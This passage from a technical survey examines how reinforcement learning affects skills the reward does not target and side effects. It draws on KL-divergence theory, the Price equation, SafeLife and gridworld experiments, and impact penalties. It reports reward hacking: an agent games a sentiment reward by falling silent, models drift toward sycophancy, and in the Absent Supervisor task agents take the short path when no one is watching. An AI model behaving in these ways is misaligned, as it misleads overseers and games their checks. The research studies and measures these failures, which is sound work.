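To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on a small task, sorting images of digits into even and odd, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image. The network had already learned to recognize clothing, so they could test how much of that it forgot. Across roughly 500 runs per method, KL divergence from the base model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. They then worked out which correct labels required the least change to the base model, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot less than the reward-trained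 network. Another, trained to imitate the outputs of a reward-trained network, did about as well as the network it imitated. Low forgetting therefore came from the behavior the network learned, and imitation can achieve it with the right demonstrations.

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four methods on the chemistry task, to separate the effect of using the model's own attempts from that of learning from failures:

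| Method | Source of attempts | Learns from failures | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No | High |

The source of the attempts explained the difference in side effects, but learning from failures may still matter for competence. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts, with fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts. On the same prompts, GRPO was 10.9 percentage points more accurate. Repeating the fine-tuning with fresh attempts reduced the gap to 7.7 points.

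The theorem in *RL's Razor* explains how closeness can arise without a KL penalty. Let $P^*$ be the set of policies that always succeed and $\Pi$ the set that the model can represent. With a reward of 0 or 1, and under suitable conditions, training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

In the proof, each round of training has two steps. The first discards the failures and keeps the successes in their existing proportions, which gives the distribution closest to the model's current one that always succeeds. The second fits the model to that distribution as well as possible. The theorem assumes a single decision per attempt and a mathematically convenient family of policies that generally excludes neural networks, so Shenfeld and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of a tendency, not a guarantee. The theorem also uses the divergence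 in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting in their experiments.

The theorem also exposes a weakness in the argument as it applies to side effects. Suppose the base model behaves as follows, and only delivery earns reward:

| Result of an attempt | Base model | Closest policy that always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Box delivered, vase intact | 40% | 80% |
| Box delivered, vase broken | 10% | 20% |
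| Box not delivered, vase intact | 50% | 0% |

The robot breaks the vase in one of every five successful deliveries, both before and after training. Breakage per attempt doubles because the robot succeeds twice as often. An imitator of people who always go around the vase could bring breakage to zero, but it would have to move further from the base model, by 0.92 instead of 0.69. Staying close to the base model preserves both careful and careless habits, so it is an advantage only if the base model is more careful than the available demonstrators.

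### How strong the evidence for closeness is

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, using OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO and supervised fine-tuning used the same school-level mathematics questions, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the demonstrations for fine-tuning. The scores below are the fractions of questions or instructions the model got right.

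| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

GRPO preserved more performance than fine-tuning did on the last three benchmarks, and its KL divergence from the base model rose more slowly and leveled off at a lower value. But it still lost 21 percentage points on instruction following, which is probably the skill in the table most relevant to side effects, since users often state limits as instructions.

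Rajani and colleagues note that the learning rate that worked for fine-tuning was about fifty times the one that worked for GRPO, and that raising GRPO's rate made training unstable. This confound could explain much of the gap in divergence and in how far the weights moved. They suspected that large changes in the middle layers had damaged stored facts, though freezing part of the network during fine-tuning helped on one knowledge benchmark but not on others.

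This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, because its language-model experiments tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods. *Retaining by Doing* also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting caused by fine-tuning, but the model then performed worse on the new task. The tests of forgetting included two safety datasets, which makes the study somewhat more relevant to careful behavior, though the headline figures are averages that also include mathematics and other skills. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the base model's own correct answers did not prevent the forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

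Piskorz and colleagues traced forgetting mainly to the learning rate, and found that a low rate could still give top performance on the new task with one of their two objectives. At equal learning rates, text from the larger teacher model caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own text in nearly every comparison. This shows that on-policy data is not always what prevents forgetting. It does not directly refute *RL's Razor*, because the student received the teacher's full set of probabilities for every word, which is far more information than an ordinary demonstration or an outcome reward provides. Under the other objective, on-policy text reduced how much of the teacher's incidental style the student picked up, which modestly favors on-policy training where the teacher has bad habits.

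Newer tests are less favorable to reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that read images and text and trained them on five recent kinds of task in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning lost earlier skills. Luo and colleagues suggest that forgetting looked milder in older studies because the benchmarks were narrow or because the models had probably already been trained on similar material.

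The proposed link between forgetting and KL divergence also has exceptions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reward-trained model kept more of its earlier skill than the imitation-trained model, even though its outputs had diverged further from the base model. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of drift and compared fine-tuning to on-policy correction by a teacher. The two resulting models drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

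The studies give decent evidence that reinforcement learning often preserves more skills than ordinary fine-tuning, and weaker evidence that a small KL divergence is the reason. Retained skill is also only a proxy for avoiding side effects. The code-repair experiments check whether a model can still program after training on edits, but a model that passes this check can still rewrite more of a file than anyone asked for.

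### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

If closeness to a careful base model is valuable, a developer might try to enforce it with a KL penalty. But as Luo and colleagues note, GRPO measures the divergence on the tasks in the current training set. A penalty computed in rooms without vases gives little information about behavior in rooms that have them. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the penalty made little difference in most settings. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed the learning of new tasks without reducing forgetting.

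Measured in the right situations, KL divergence does give a guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove that

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})-\eta(\pi)|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the expected score on an earlier task, $B$ the range of that score, $H$ the maximum number of words or word fragments in a response, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average divergence per fragment on the earlier task. A damage score could play the part of $\eta$. But the guarantee is expensive. To keep the expected change in a score between 0 and 1 below 0.1, the total divergence over the whole response must stay below 0.02 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At 10 nats the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

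Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to its base model does not necessarily keep it close to the trusted people the model imitates. Suppose those people never throw boxes, but the base model gives throwing a 1% chance because its data did not rule it out. An agent that always throws boxes is then only 4.6 nats from the base model in KL divergence, but infinitely far from the people.

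Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors those with short programs. Take any explanation of how the demonstrators behave, and add a clause under which they switch to maximizing reward once some new event occurs. The altered explanation fits all past data equally well, and if the event and the reward are simple to describe, its program is only slightly longer. A careful predictor therefore has to give it some weight. When the event happens, a reward-seeking agent can adopt that behavior for a KL cost below

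$$\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)}{\log 2},$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ the reward function, $E$ the event, $v$ the level of reward that the agent aims for, $\xi$ the probability that the base model gives to the history so far, and $d$ a small constant. Neither the number of remaining steps nor the carefulness of the demonstrators appears in the bound. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened, which it does extremely slowly.

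Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a language model that played a teacher talking to a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Instead of a penalty, they gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 word fragments. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the scorer rated each empty reply as neutral, which added up to plenty of reward over a long run. The agent used much of its budget to start the silence and little to continue it. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

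This is reward hacking, and the theorem's idealized predictor is not a neural network. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether the best-rewarded behavior is generally simple. But the experiment does show that an agent can depart drastically from ordinary human behavior under a fairly tight limit on divergence. It also shows why the total divergence matters more than the average per word, since silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget and so a lower average.

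One proposed remedy is a more cautious base model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the demonstrators' behavior assigns to it, and ask for help when the explanations disagree. If one of those explanations is true, an agent that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay close to the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent held this close to human behavior might also be less useful.

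It is still reasonable to think that staying close to the base model makes bizarre solutions less likely. Training algorithms have increasingly limited how much one update can change the probabilities of actions, and training can only reinforce methods that the agent tries. A robot that has never thrown a box is unlikely to start, even if throwing would earn more reward. But small updates can add up over a long training run, and such runs have produced solutions to problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

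A small change in words can also have large consequences, so a KL penalty is better at keeping a model's prose normal than at keeping its plans harmless. For example, raising the chance that an agent types a delete command from 1% to 50% adds about 1.6 nats to the KL divergence, and every other sentence the agent writes can stay the same.

When developers train in several rounds and use the result of each round as the reference for the next, the penalty also preserves any carelessness that earlier rounds introduced.

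## A formula for which way an unrewarded behavior moves

A robot that is indifferent to vases will break more of them after training if attempts that break vases deliver the box more often than careful ones, and fewer if they deliver it less often. Soubki and colleagues make this precise with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Here the population is the set of attempts an agent might make, and a trait is any feature of an attempt that can be scored, such as whether it broke a vase. A trait is a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it. Similarly, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, they also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

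### The Price equation

Suppose an agent makes attempt $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that attempt breaks the vase and 0 if it doesn't. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a weight $w_i$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The new probability is $p_i w_i/E[w]$, where $E[w]$ is the average weight. The new average of the trait is therefore $E[wz]/E[w]$, and the change is

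$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{E[wz]}{E[w]}-E[z]=\frac{E[wz]-E[w]E[z]}{E[w]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{E[w]}.$$

The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait tend to have above-average weights. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to that success.

Suppose a robot breaks the vase in 30% of its attempts, and the weight is the reward, which is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. If the robot makes the delivery in 90% of the attempts that break the vase and 60% of the others, the average weight is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6=0.69$. The covariance between the weight and breaking the vase is $0.27-0.69\times0.3=0.063$. Dividing this by 0.69 shows that the share of attempts that break the vase rises by 9.1 percentage points.

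| Success rate when the vase breaks | Success rate when it survives | Covariance | Breakage after one reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.063 | 39.1% |
| 60% | 90% | −0.063 | 22.2% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 30.0% |

The first row could describe a room where the detour around the vase often gets the robot stuck. This matches the incomplete-reward theorem's assumption that care reduces reward. The second row could describe a robot that drops the box when it hits something.

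As in the example for the theorem in *RL's Razor*, the reweighting only removes failures. In the first row, 39.1% of successful deliveries already broke the vase before training, so a study of successful attempts alone would find no change in breakage. Whether breakage keeps rising depends on why the careful attempts failed. If they failed through bad luck that will recur, each further reweighting multiplies the odds of breakage by 1.5, and after ten rounds the robot breaks the vase 96% of the time. If the robot learns to make careful deliveries as reliably as careless ones, the covariance falls to zero and breakage stops rising.

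Biologists usually write the equation with a second term, as in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014):

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+E[w\,\Delta z].$$

The extra term covers traits that change between parent and offspring. It is zero for broken vases, because an attempt that breaks a vase does so whichever version of the model produced it.

### The trait-hitchhiking experiments

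Soubki and colleagues weight each attempt by the probability the model gives it after an update divided by the probability it gave before, rather than by its reward. This ratio averages 1, so the equation's denominator disappears and the equation holds exactly for any update, whatever caused it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the equation an identity that follows from definitions, not a prediction. Close agreement with measurement therefore mostly shows that a modest sample of attempts is enough to estimate the covariance, and it is less informative than the result about which traits moved.

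The first experiment simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determined how likely an answer was to earn reward. The trait was correlated with that quality but did not itself affect the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

The second trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the suggestions were right and tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They measured sycophancy as the increase in the probability that the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested that answer rather than a different wrong one.

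Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with none, ended up ignoring them. The Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always copying the suggestion.

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by copying a suggestion that is right half the time. This sycophancy is therefore more like a shortcut than like the foxes' ears. But many side effects are also shortcuts, and the equation applies to both kinds of trait in the same way.

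In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to study Qwen3.5-2B-Base during GRPO training on school mathematics. Before training, they picked the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third stayed near its starting level overall. Estimated and measured changes in the first two groups had a correlation of 0.98. The features mostly stopped moving after three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving.

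This result required freezing the layers where the features were measured. When training changed every layer, the equation's second term was on average 55% as large as the total change for the positively correlated features. One of these features weakened over the first three updates even though selection favored it. Internal features are therefore harder to track than side effects such as broken vases. Nobody identified what the 15 features represented, so sycophancy is the only clearly undesirable trait that the experiments showed increasing.

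### What the base model makes possible

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=p(1-p)(w_1-w_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait, and $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the average weights with and without it. A behavior that the base model never shows has $p=0$ and cannot spread, however well it would pay. If the robot in the first row of the table had started with 1% breakage instead of 30%, one reweighting would have raised it only to 1.5%.

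Rare behaviors have a further disadvantage in practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate rule for GRPO,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of the behavior's odds, $k$ a constant of the training setup, and $g$ the behavior's reward advantage in standard deviations. With the same advantage, a behavior found in 1% of attempts gains log-odds about 21 times more slowly than one found in 30%.

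In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one particular movie quote and gave no reward for near misses. In some runs, they first raised the quote's probability by fine-tuning on it.

| Model | Probability of the quote before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
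| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned first | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned first | 42.8% | 100% |

The first four models differ in more than their starting probabilities, but the last two rows show that the same models could learn the quote once they sometimes produced it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests estimating this limit before training by counting how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success with the new behavior. In groups of sixteen, a behavior with a 3.52% probability appears in about 44% of groups, and one with a 0.48% probability in about 7%. Near the limit, the outcome depends largely on luck, so a single run can mislead in either direction.

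Partial credit can overcome the limit. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for coming closer to the quote, its final success rate rose from 10.0% to 48.8%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone, and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. A reward that also increases with speed might similarly lead a robot, in small stages, to a rough way of moving that it never tried at first.

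The limit applies to good habits too. If the base model never goes around vases, reinforcement learning has no careful attempts to strengthen, even if careful attempts would succeed more often. Earlier training affects which habits reinforcement learning can strengthen. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the pretraining data changed the patterns that reinforcement learning later amplified.

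### What the formula leaves out

With the reward as the weight, the formula predicts how a behavior will change, and it can be wrong. One reason is that a neural network generalizes between prompts. If no training room contains a vase, the covariance between reward and breakage in training is zero, but an agent that learns to hurry in those rooms may also hurry in rooms with vases and break them. Reflection AI saw a mild version of this. Some of its training tasks required the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the agent then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The company had to add penalties to stop it.

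Pooling different tasks can also produce a misleading covariance. Suppose a robot breaks a vase in 50% of its attempts in an easy room and 10% in a hard one. It succeeds 90% of the time in the easy room and 60% in the hard one, whether or not a vase breaks. If half the attempts are in each room, breakage and success are positively correlated overall, and the formula predicts that breakage will rise from 30% to 34%. But GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task, and within each room the covariance is zero, so there is no reason to expect a rise.

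The opposite mistake is to treat an overall rise in a behavior as a general preference for it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), one style of reasoning seemed to spread during training, but its share matched the share of problems it suited. The model had learned which style to use for which problem. A robot could likewise become more careless in wide rooms and more careful in narrow ones, and whether it became more careless on average would depend on the mix of rooms in the training set.

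The formula also omits random drift. If breakage has no effect on success and 11 of 16 attempts deliver the box, the share of those 11 that broke a vase will typically differ from the true 30% by about 14 percentage points. Training then reinforces whichever behavior happened to be overrepresented among them. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but small errors can accumulate.

Random rewards have zero expected covariance with every trait, but training on them can still change a model substantially. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. On 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed. Random rewards on a narrow set of prompts improved a Qwen model's mathematics, which Clay and colleagues attribute to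 training that reinforced the answers each model already favored.

The covariance changes during training, as it does when the robot learns to make careful deliveries reliably. Soubki and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast a whole run, which would also require a model of how the covariance evolves.

### Estimating the covariance before training

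A developer can still estimate the initial direction cheaply. The base model makes several attempts at each training task, and the developer scores each attempt twice, once with the training reward and once with a hidden score for damage. For GRPO, the relevant quantity in each group of $G$ attempts is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i z_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage and $r$ the reward. Averaging this over tasks avoids the pooling error. A positive result means that the first updates will tend to favor damage, apart from generalization between tasks.

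Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for training with a KL penalty of strength $1/\beta$, the same formula gives the total change if the weight is $e^{\beta r}$ and training reaches the exact optimum. Every term in the formula is computed from the base model's attempts. In the vase example, breakage rises to 35.0% with $\beta=1$ and approaches 39.1% as the penalty weakens, provided that the same attempt always earns the same reward.

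Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction using reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of questions where the user held a false belief, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that corrected the mistake. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This experiment tested selection among responses, which is simpler than a full training run.

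Reflection AI has applied a similar method to real training. Before reinforcement learning began, it measured how common each behavior was, and how much reward that behavior earned, in a few dozen groups of attempts. It fitted the constant $k$ to one completed run. Across 318 runs, its forecasts of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast. It also reports correctly forecasting whether unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards, but the 0.79 correlation does not cover those forecasts.

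Two other studies extend the idea. *CriticHack* (2026) reweighted a robot's initial attempts and used the result to forecast whether training on a visual reward would make the robot handle the wrong object more often. The forecasts, made before training, were right in all three arrangements of a block-stacking task. *PoEM* (2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to preview the effects of training on a new reward, and recommends the method especially for effects that the new reward does not measure. Its experiments kept the training prompts fixed, so they don't show whether a preview would hold for a different set of tasks.

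Rare damage is the hardest to forecast. If 30% of 1,600 independent attempts break something, a developer can estimate the gap in success rates between careless and careful attempts with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If only 1% break something, that is about 16 attempts, and the standard error grows to about 8 points. A mistake that the base model makes once in ten thousand attempts, such as deleting the wrong folder, would probably not appear in the sample.

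## Simulated worlds with a hidden safety score

Researchers have studied how a full training run affects side effects by training agents in small simulated worlds and recording a hidden score alongside the visible reward. If the visible reward rises and the hidden score lags behind, the agent is earning its reward in a way the designer did not want. Experimenters can also rerun the same world without the agent to see which changes the agent caused.

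### The box-pushing task

In the side-effects task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues put a box between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. If it pushes the box down, the box ends up in a corner and stays there for good. If it walks around and pushes the box to the right, someone can still push it back. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the exact scores:

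| Route | Steps | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Go around and push it to the right | 7 | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learns only from its current behavior, while Rainbow also reuses old experience. Both learned to collect a high visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. DeepMind (2017) called the results unsurprising because the algorithms were not designed to solve such problems.

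The corner route earns two extra points only because the reward subtracts one point per step, so the task satisfies the main assumption of the incomplete-reward theorem by design. The experiment shows that ordinary agents find and take small gains of this kind, but it gives no evidence about how often such gains exist in real tasks.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its environment on Conway's Game of Life so that many side effects are possible without anyone placing them by hand. In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbors, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each new cell in a marked blue area or one point for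 each unwanted red cell it removes, plus one point for reaching the exit.

Green patterns lie among these targets. They don't affect the reward, but they are fragile, and a single extra cell beside one can make it collapse several steps later. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route.

To measure the damage, the experimenter lets the world run for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and does the same with a copy in which the agent never acted. Let $\rho(x)$ be the share of those steps in which location $x$ holds a green cell. The side-effect score is

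$$\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\rho_{\text{agent}},\,\rho_{\text{no agent}})}{\sum_x \rho_{\text{no agent}}(x)},$$

where EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Shifting a cell slightly costs little, and creating or destroying one costs 1. An untouched board scores 0 and a board with every green cell destroyed scores 1. The long simulation catches delayed damage, and it also forgives disturbances that heal by themselves.

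Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO modifies. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. After that, the agents kept improving at the tasks without becoming safer. The fully trained agents completed 48% of the pattern-creation task with a side-effect score of 0.35, and 76% of the removal task with a score of 0.27.

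Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage partly to the agents' mistakes but more to the reward, which often favored a destructive route. In one set of levels, an agent could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that regrow when disturbed. The green route was far easier to walk, and the side-effect score there was 0.62.

### Skill and damage

The early improvement in SafeLife suggests that more skilled agents do less damage to their surroundings, up to a point. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this more closely by comparing an agent that acts at random, a PPO agent, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. They tested each agent on 13,000 pattern-creation levels of varying difficulty. An agent passed a level if it filled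 at least half of the target area and reached the exit in time. The last column below divides the average side-effect score by the pass rate.

| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Side-effect score | Side effects per level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 9.7% | 0.688 | 7.1 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.229 | 5.3 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 | 2.7 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 | 0.83 |
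| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 | 0.48 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 | 0.36 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 | 0.34 |

Every trained agent did less than half as much damage as the random one, but among the trained agents, damage did not consistently rise or fall with skill. The DQN with the least training had the lowest average damage, but it passed fewer levels than the random agent. Average damage is hard to compare between agents with unequal success, and the last column ranks them very differently. Someone who needs a certain number of levels completed would get about a fifteenth as much damage from the best PPO agent as from that DQN, but over a fixed number of attempts the two agents would do nearly the same damage.

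Burden and colleagues also compared individual episodes. For PPO, damage was low when the agent earned almost no reward, peaked at about 40% of the maximum reward, and then declined. They suggest that an agent does the most harm when it only partly knows what to do. When it earned nothing, it may have been stuck in a loop, which does little damage. Longer episodes tended to be more destructive, which fits the argument that shorter routes reduce damage.

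However, the episodes took place on different levels, and the easiest levels contained no green cells. Some of the high-reward episodes may have been harmless because there was nothing to break. The hump is therefore weaker evidence than the table's rows of what happens as one agent improves.

### Penalizing impact in general

Robot designers often limit a particular kind of damage during training, but someone must define that damage first. An impact penalty is meant to work without such a definition. The simplest version penalizes the agent for every cell that is no longer in its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley found that this failed badly in levels where cells called spawners keep producing new yellow patterns. In the removal task with spawners, a moderate penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the original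 board.

Penalizing every irreversible action doesn't work either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that even the careful route in the box task is irreversible in a strict sense. The agent can push the box back to where it was, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state.

Attainable utility preservation instead penalizes changes in what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replace the task reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

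$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The designer picks $n$ auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of goal $i$ the agent could achieve from then on if it took action $a$ now, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and there is one auxiliary goal, of which the agent could achieve 10 units after doing nothing but only 4 after smashing a pattern. If it smashes the pattern, the penalty reduces its reward by 0.6.

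The penalty uses the absolute difference, so it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

Actions that are easy to undo receive a small penalty. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the values it can attain from them differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. They used $\gamma = 0.97$, which makes the limit 1 for a single step and 8.8 for ten steps, compared with 33.3 for an irreversible change.

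In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used just one auxiliary goal, which was learned rather than chosen by hand. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress each screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could obtain, before training on the task with the penalty. The results below are relative to PPO without a penalty.

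| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing patterns | about equal | about 75% |

These are large reductions for a method with no information about green cells, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. In further trials on the easiest task, the method's default settings reached 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, a smaller benefit than in the table's first row. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but some settings reduced them without losing reward even when every episode used a new level.

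### The trade-off with performance

If the penalty is too strong, the agent avoids damage by doing nothing. In Wainwright and Eckersley's creation task without spawners, raising the simple penalty from 0 to 2 cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.13, but also cut the share of the task completed from 48% to 27%.

*Weights & Biases' Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a wider search over penalty strengths. It combined the results into one score,

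$$75\,(\text{reward})+25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right)-200\,(\text{side effects}).$$

By this formula, even an agent that performs the task perfectly and instantly scores zero if it disrupts half of the green cells. In pattern creation with spawners, agents could get fairly high reward or low side effects, but not both. All of them scored below zero, so an agent that stood still would have done better.

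In pattern removal, small penalties made little difference. Above a penalty of about 0.35, performance fell quickly and side effects at first got worse too, dropping to near zero only once the agents had stopped attempting the task. In the navigation levels, no penalty taught the agents to reliably prefer the robust yellow patterns.

Turner and colleagues dispute that this trade-off is inevitable. It may hold for an agent that already earns the maximum reward, but real agents don't, and theirs sometimes earned more with the penalty than without it. They suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn as well as restraining it. But when they increased the penalty too far, their agent also stopped moving. A well-designed penalty can evidently reduce side effects in reinforcement learning, but a developer can't tell whether its strength is right without measuring damage separately.

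### Language models in text gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the gridworlds for language models by drawing each grid in text characters. The prompt gave the current grid, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves. It did not explain the goal, the reward or what counted as safe.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Two of their four training tasks have a hidden score that differs from the reward:

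- In Absent Supervisor, the short way to the goal crosses a tile that costs 30 points if a supervisor is watching, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points every time.
- In Boat Race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score counts progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much visible reward as sailing laps.

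The scores before training are averages over several runs, and those after training are approximate.

| Score | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, before: visible | −50.0 | −47.2 | −50.0 | −62.5 |
| Absent Supervisor, before: hidden | −50.0 | −52.6 | −56.0 | −62.5 |
| Absent Supervisor, after: visible | far above hidden | far above hidden | 25 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, after: hidden | near 0 | near 0 | 10 | 25 |
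| Boat Race, before: visible | −35.6 | −31.9 | −24.2 | −35.2 |
| Boat Race, before: hidden | −29.2 | −24.8 | −23.1 | −28.7 |
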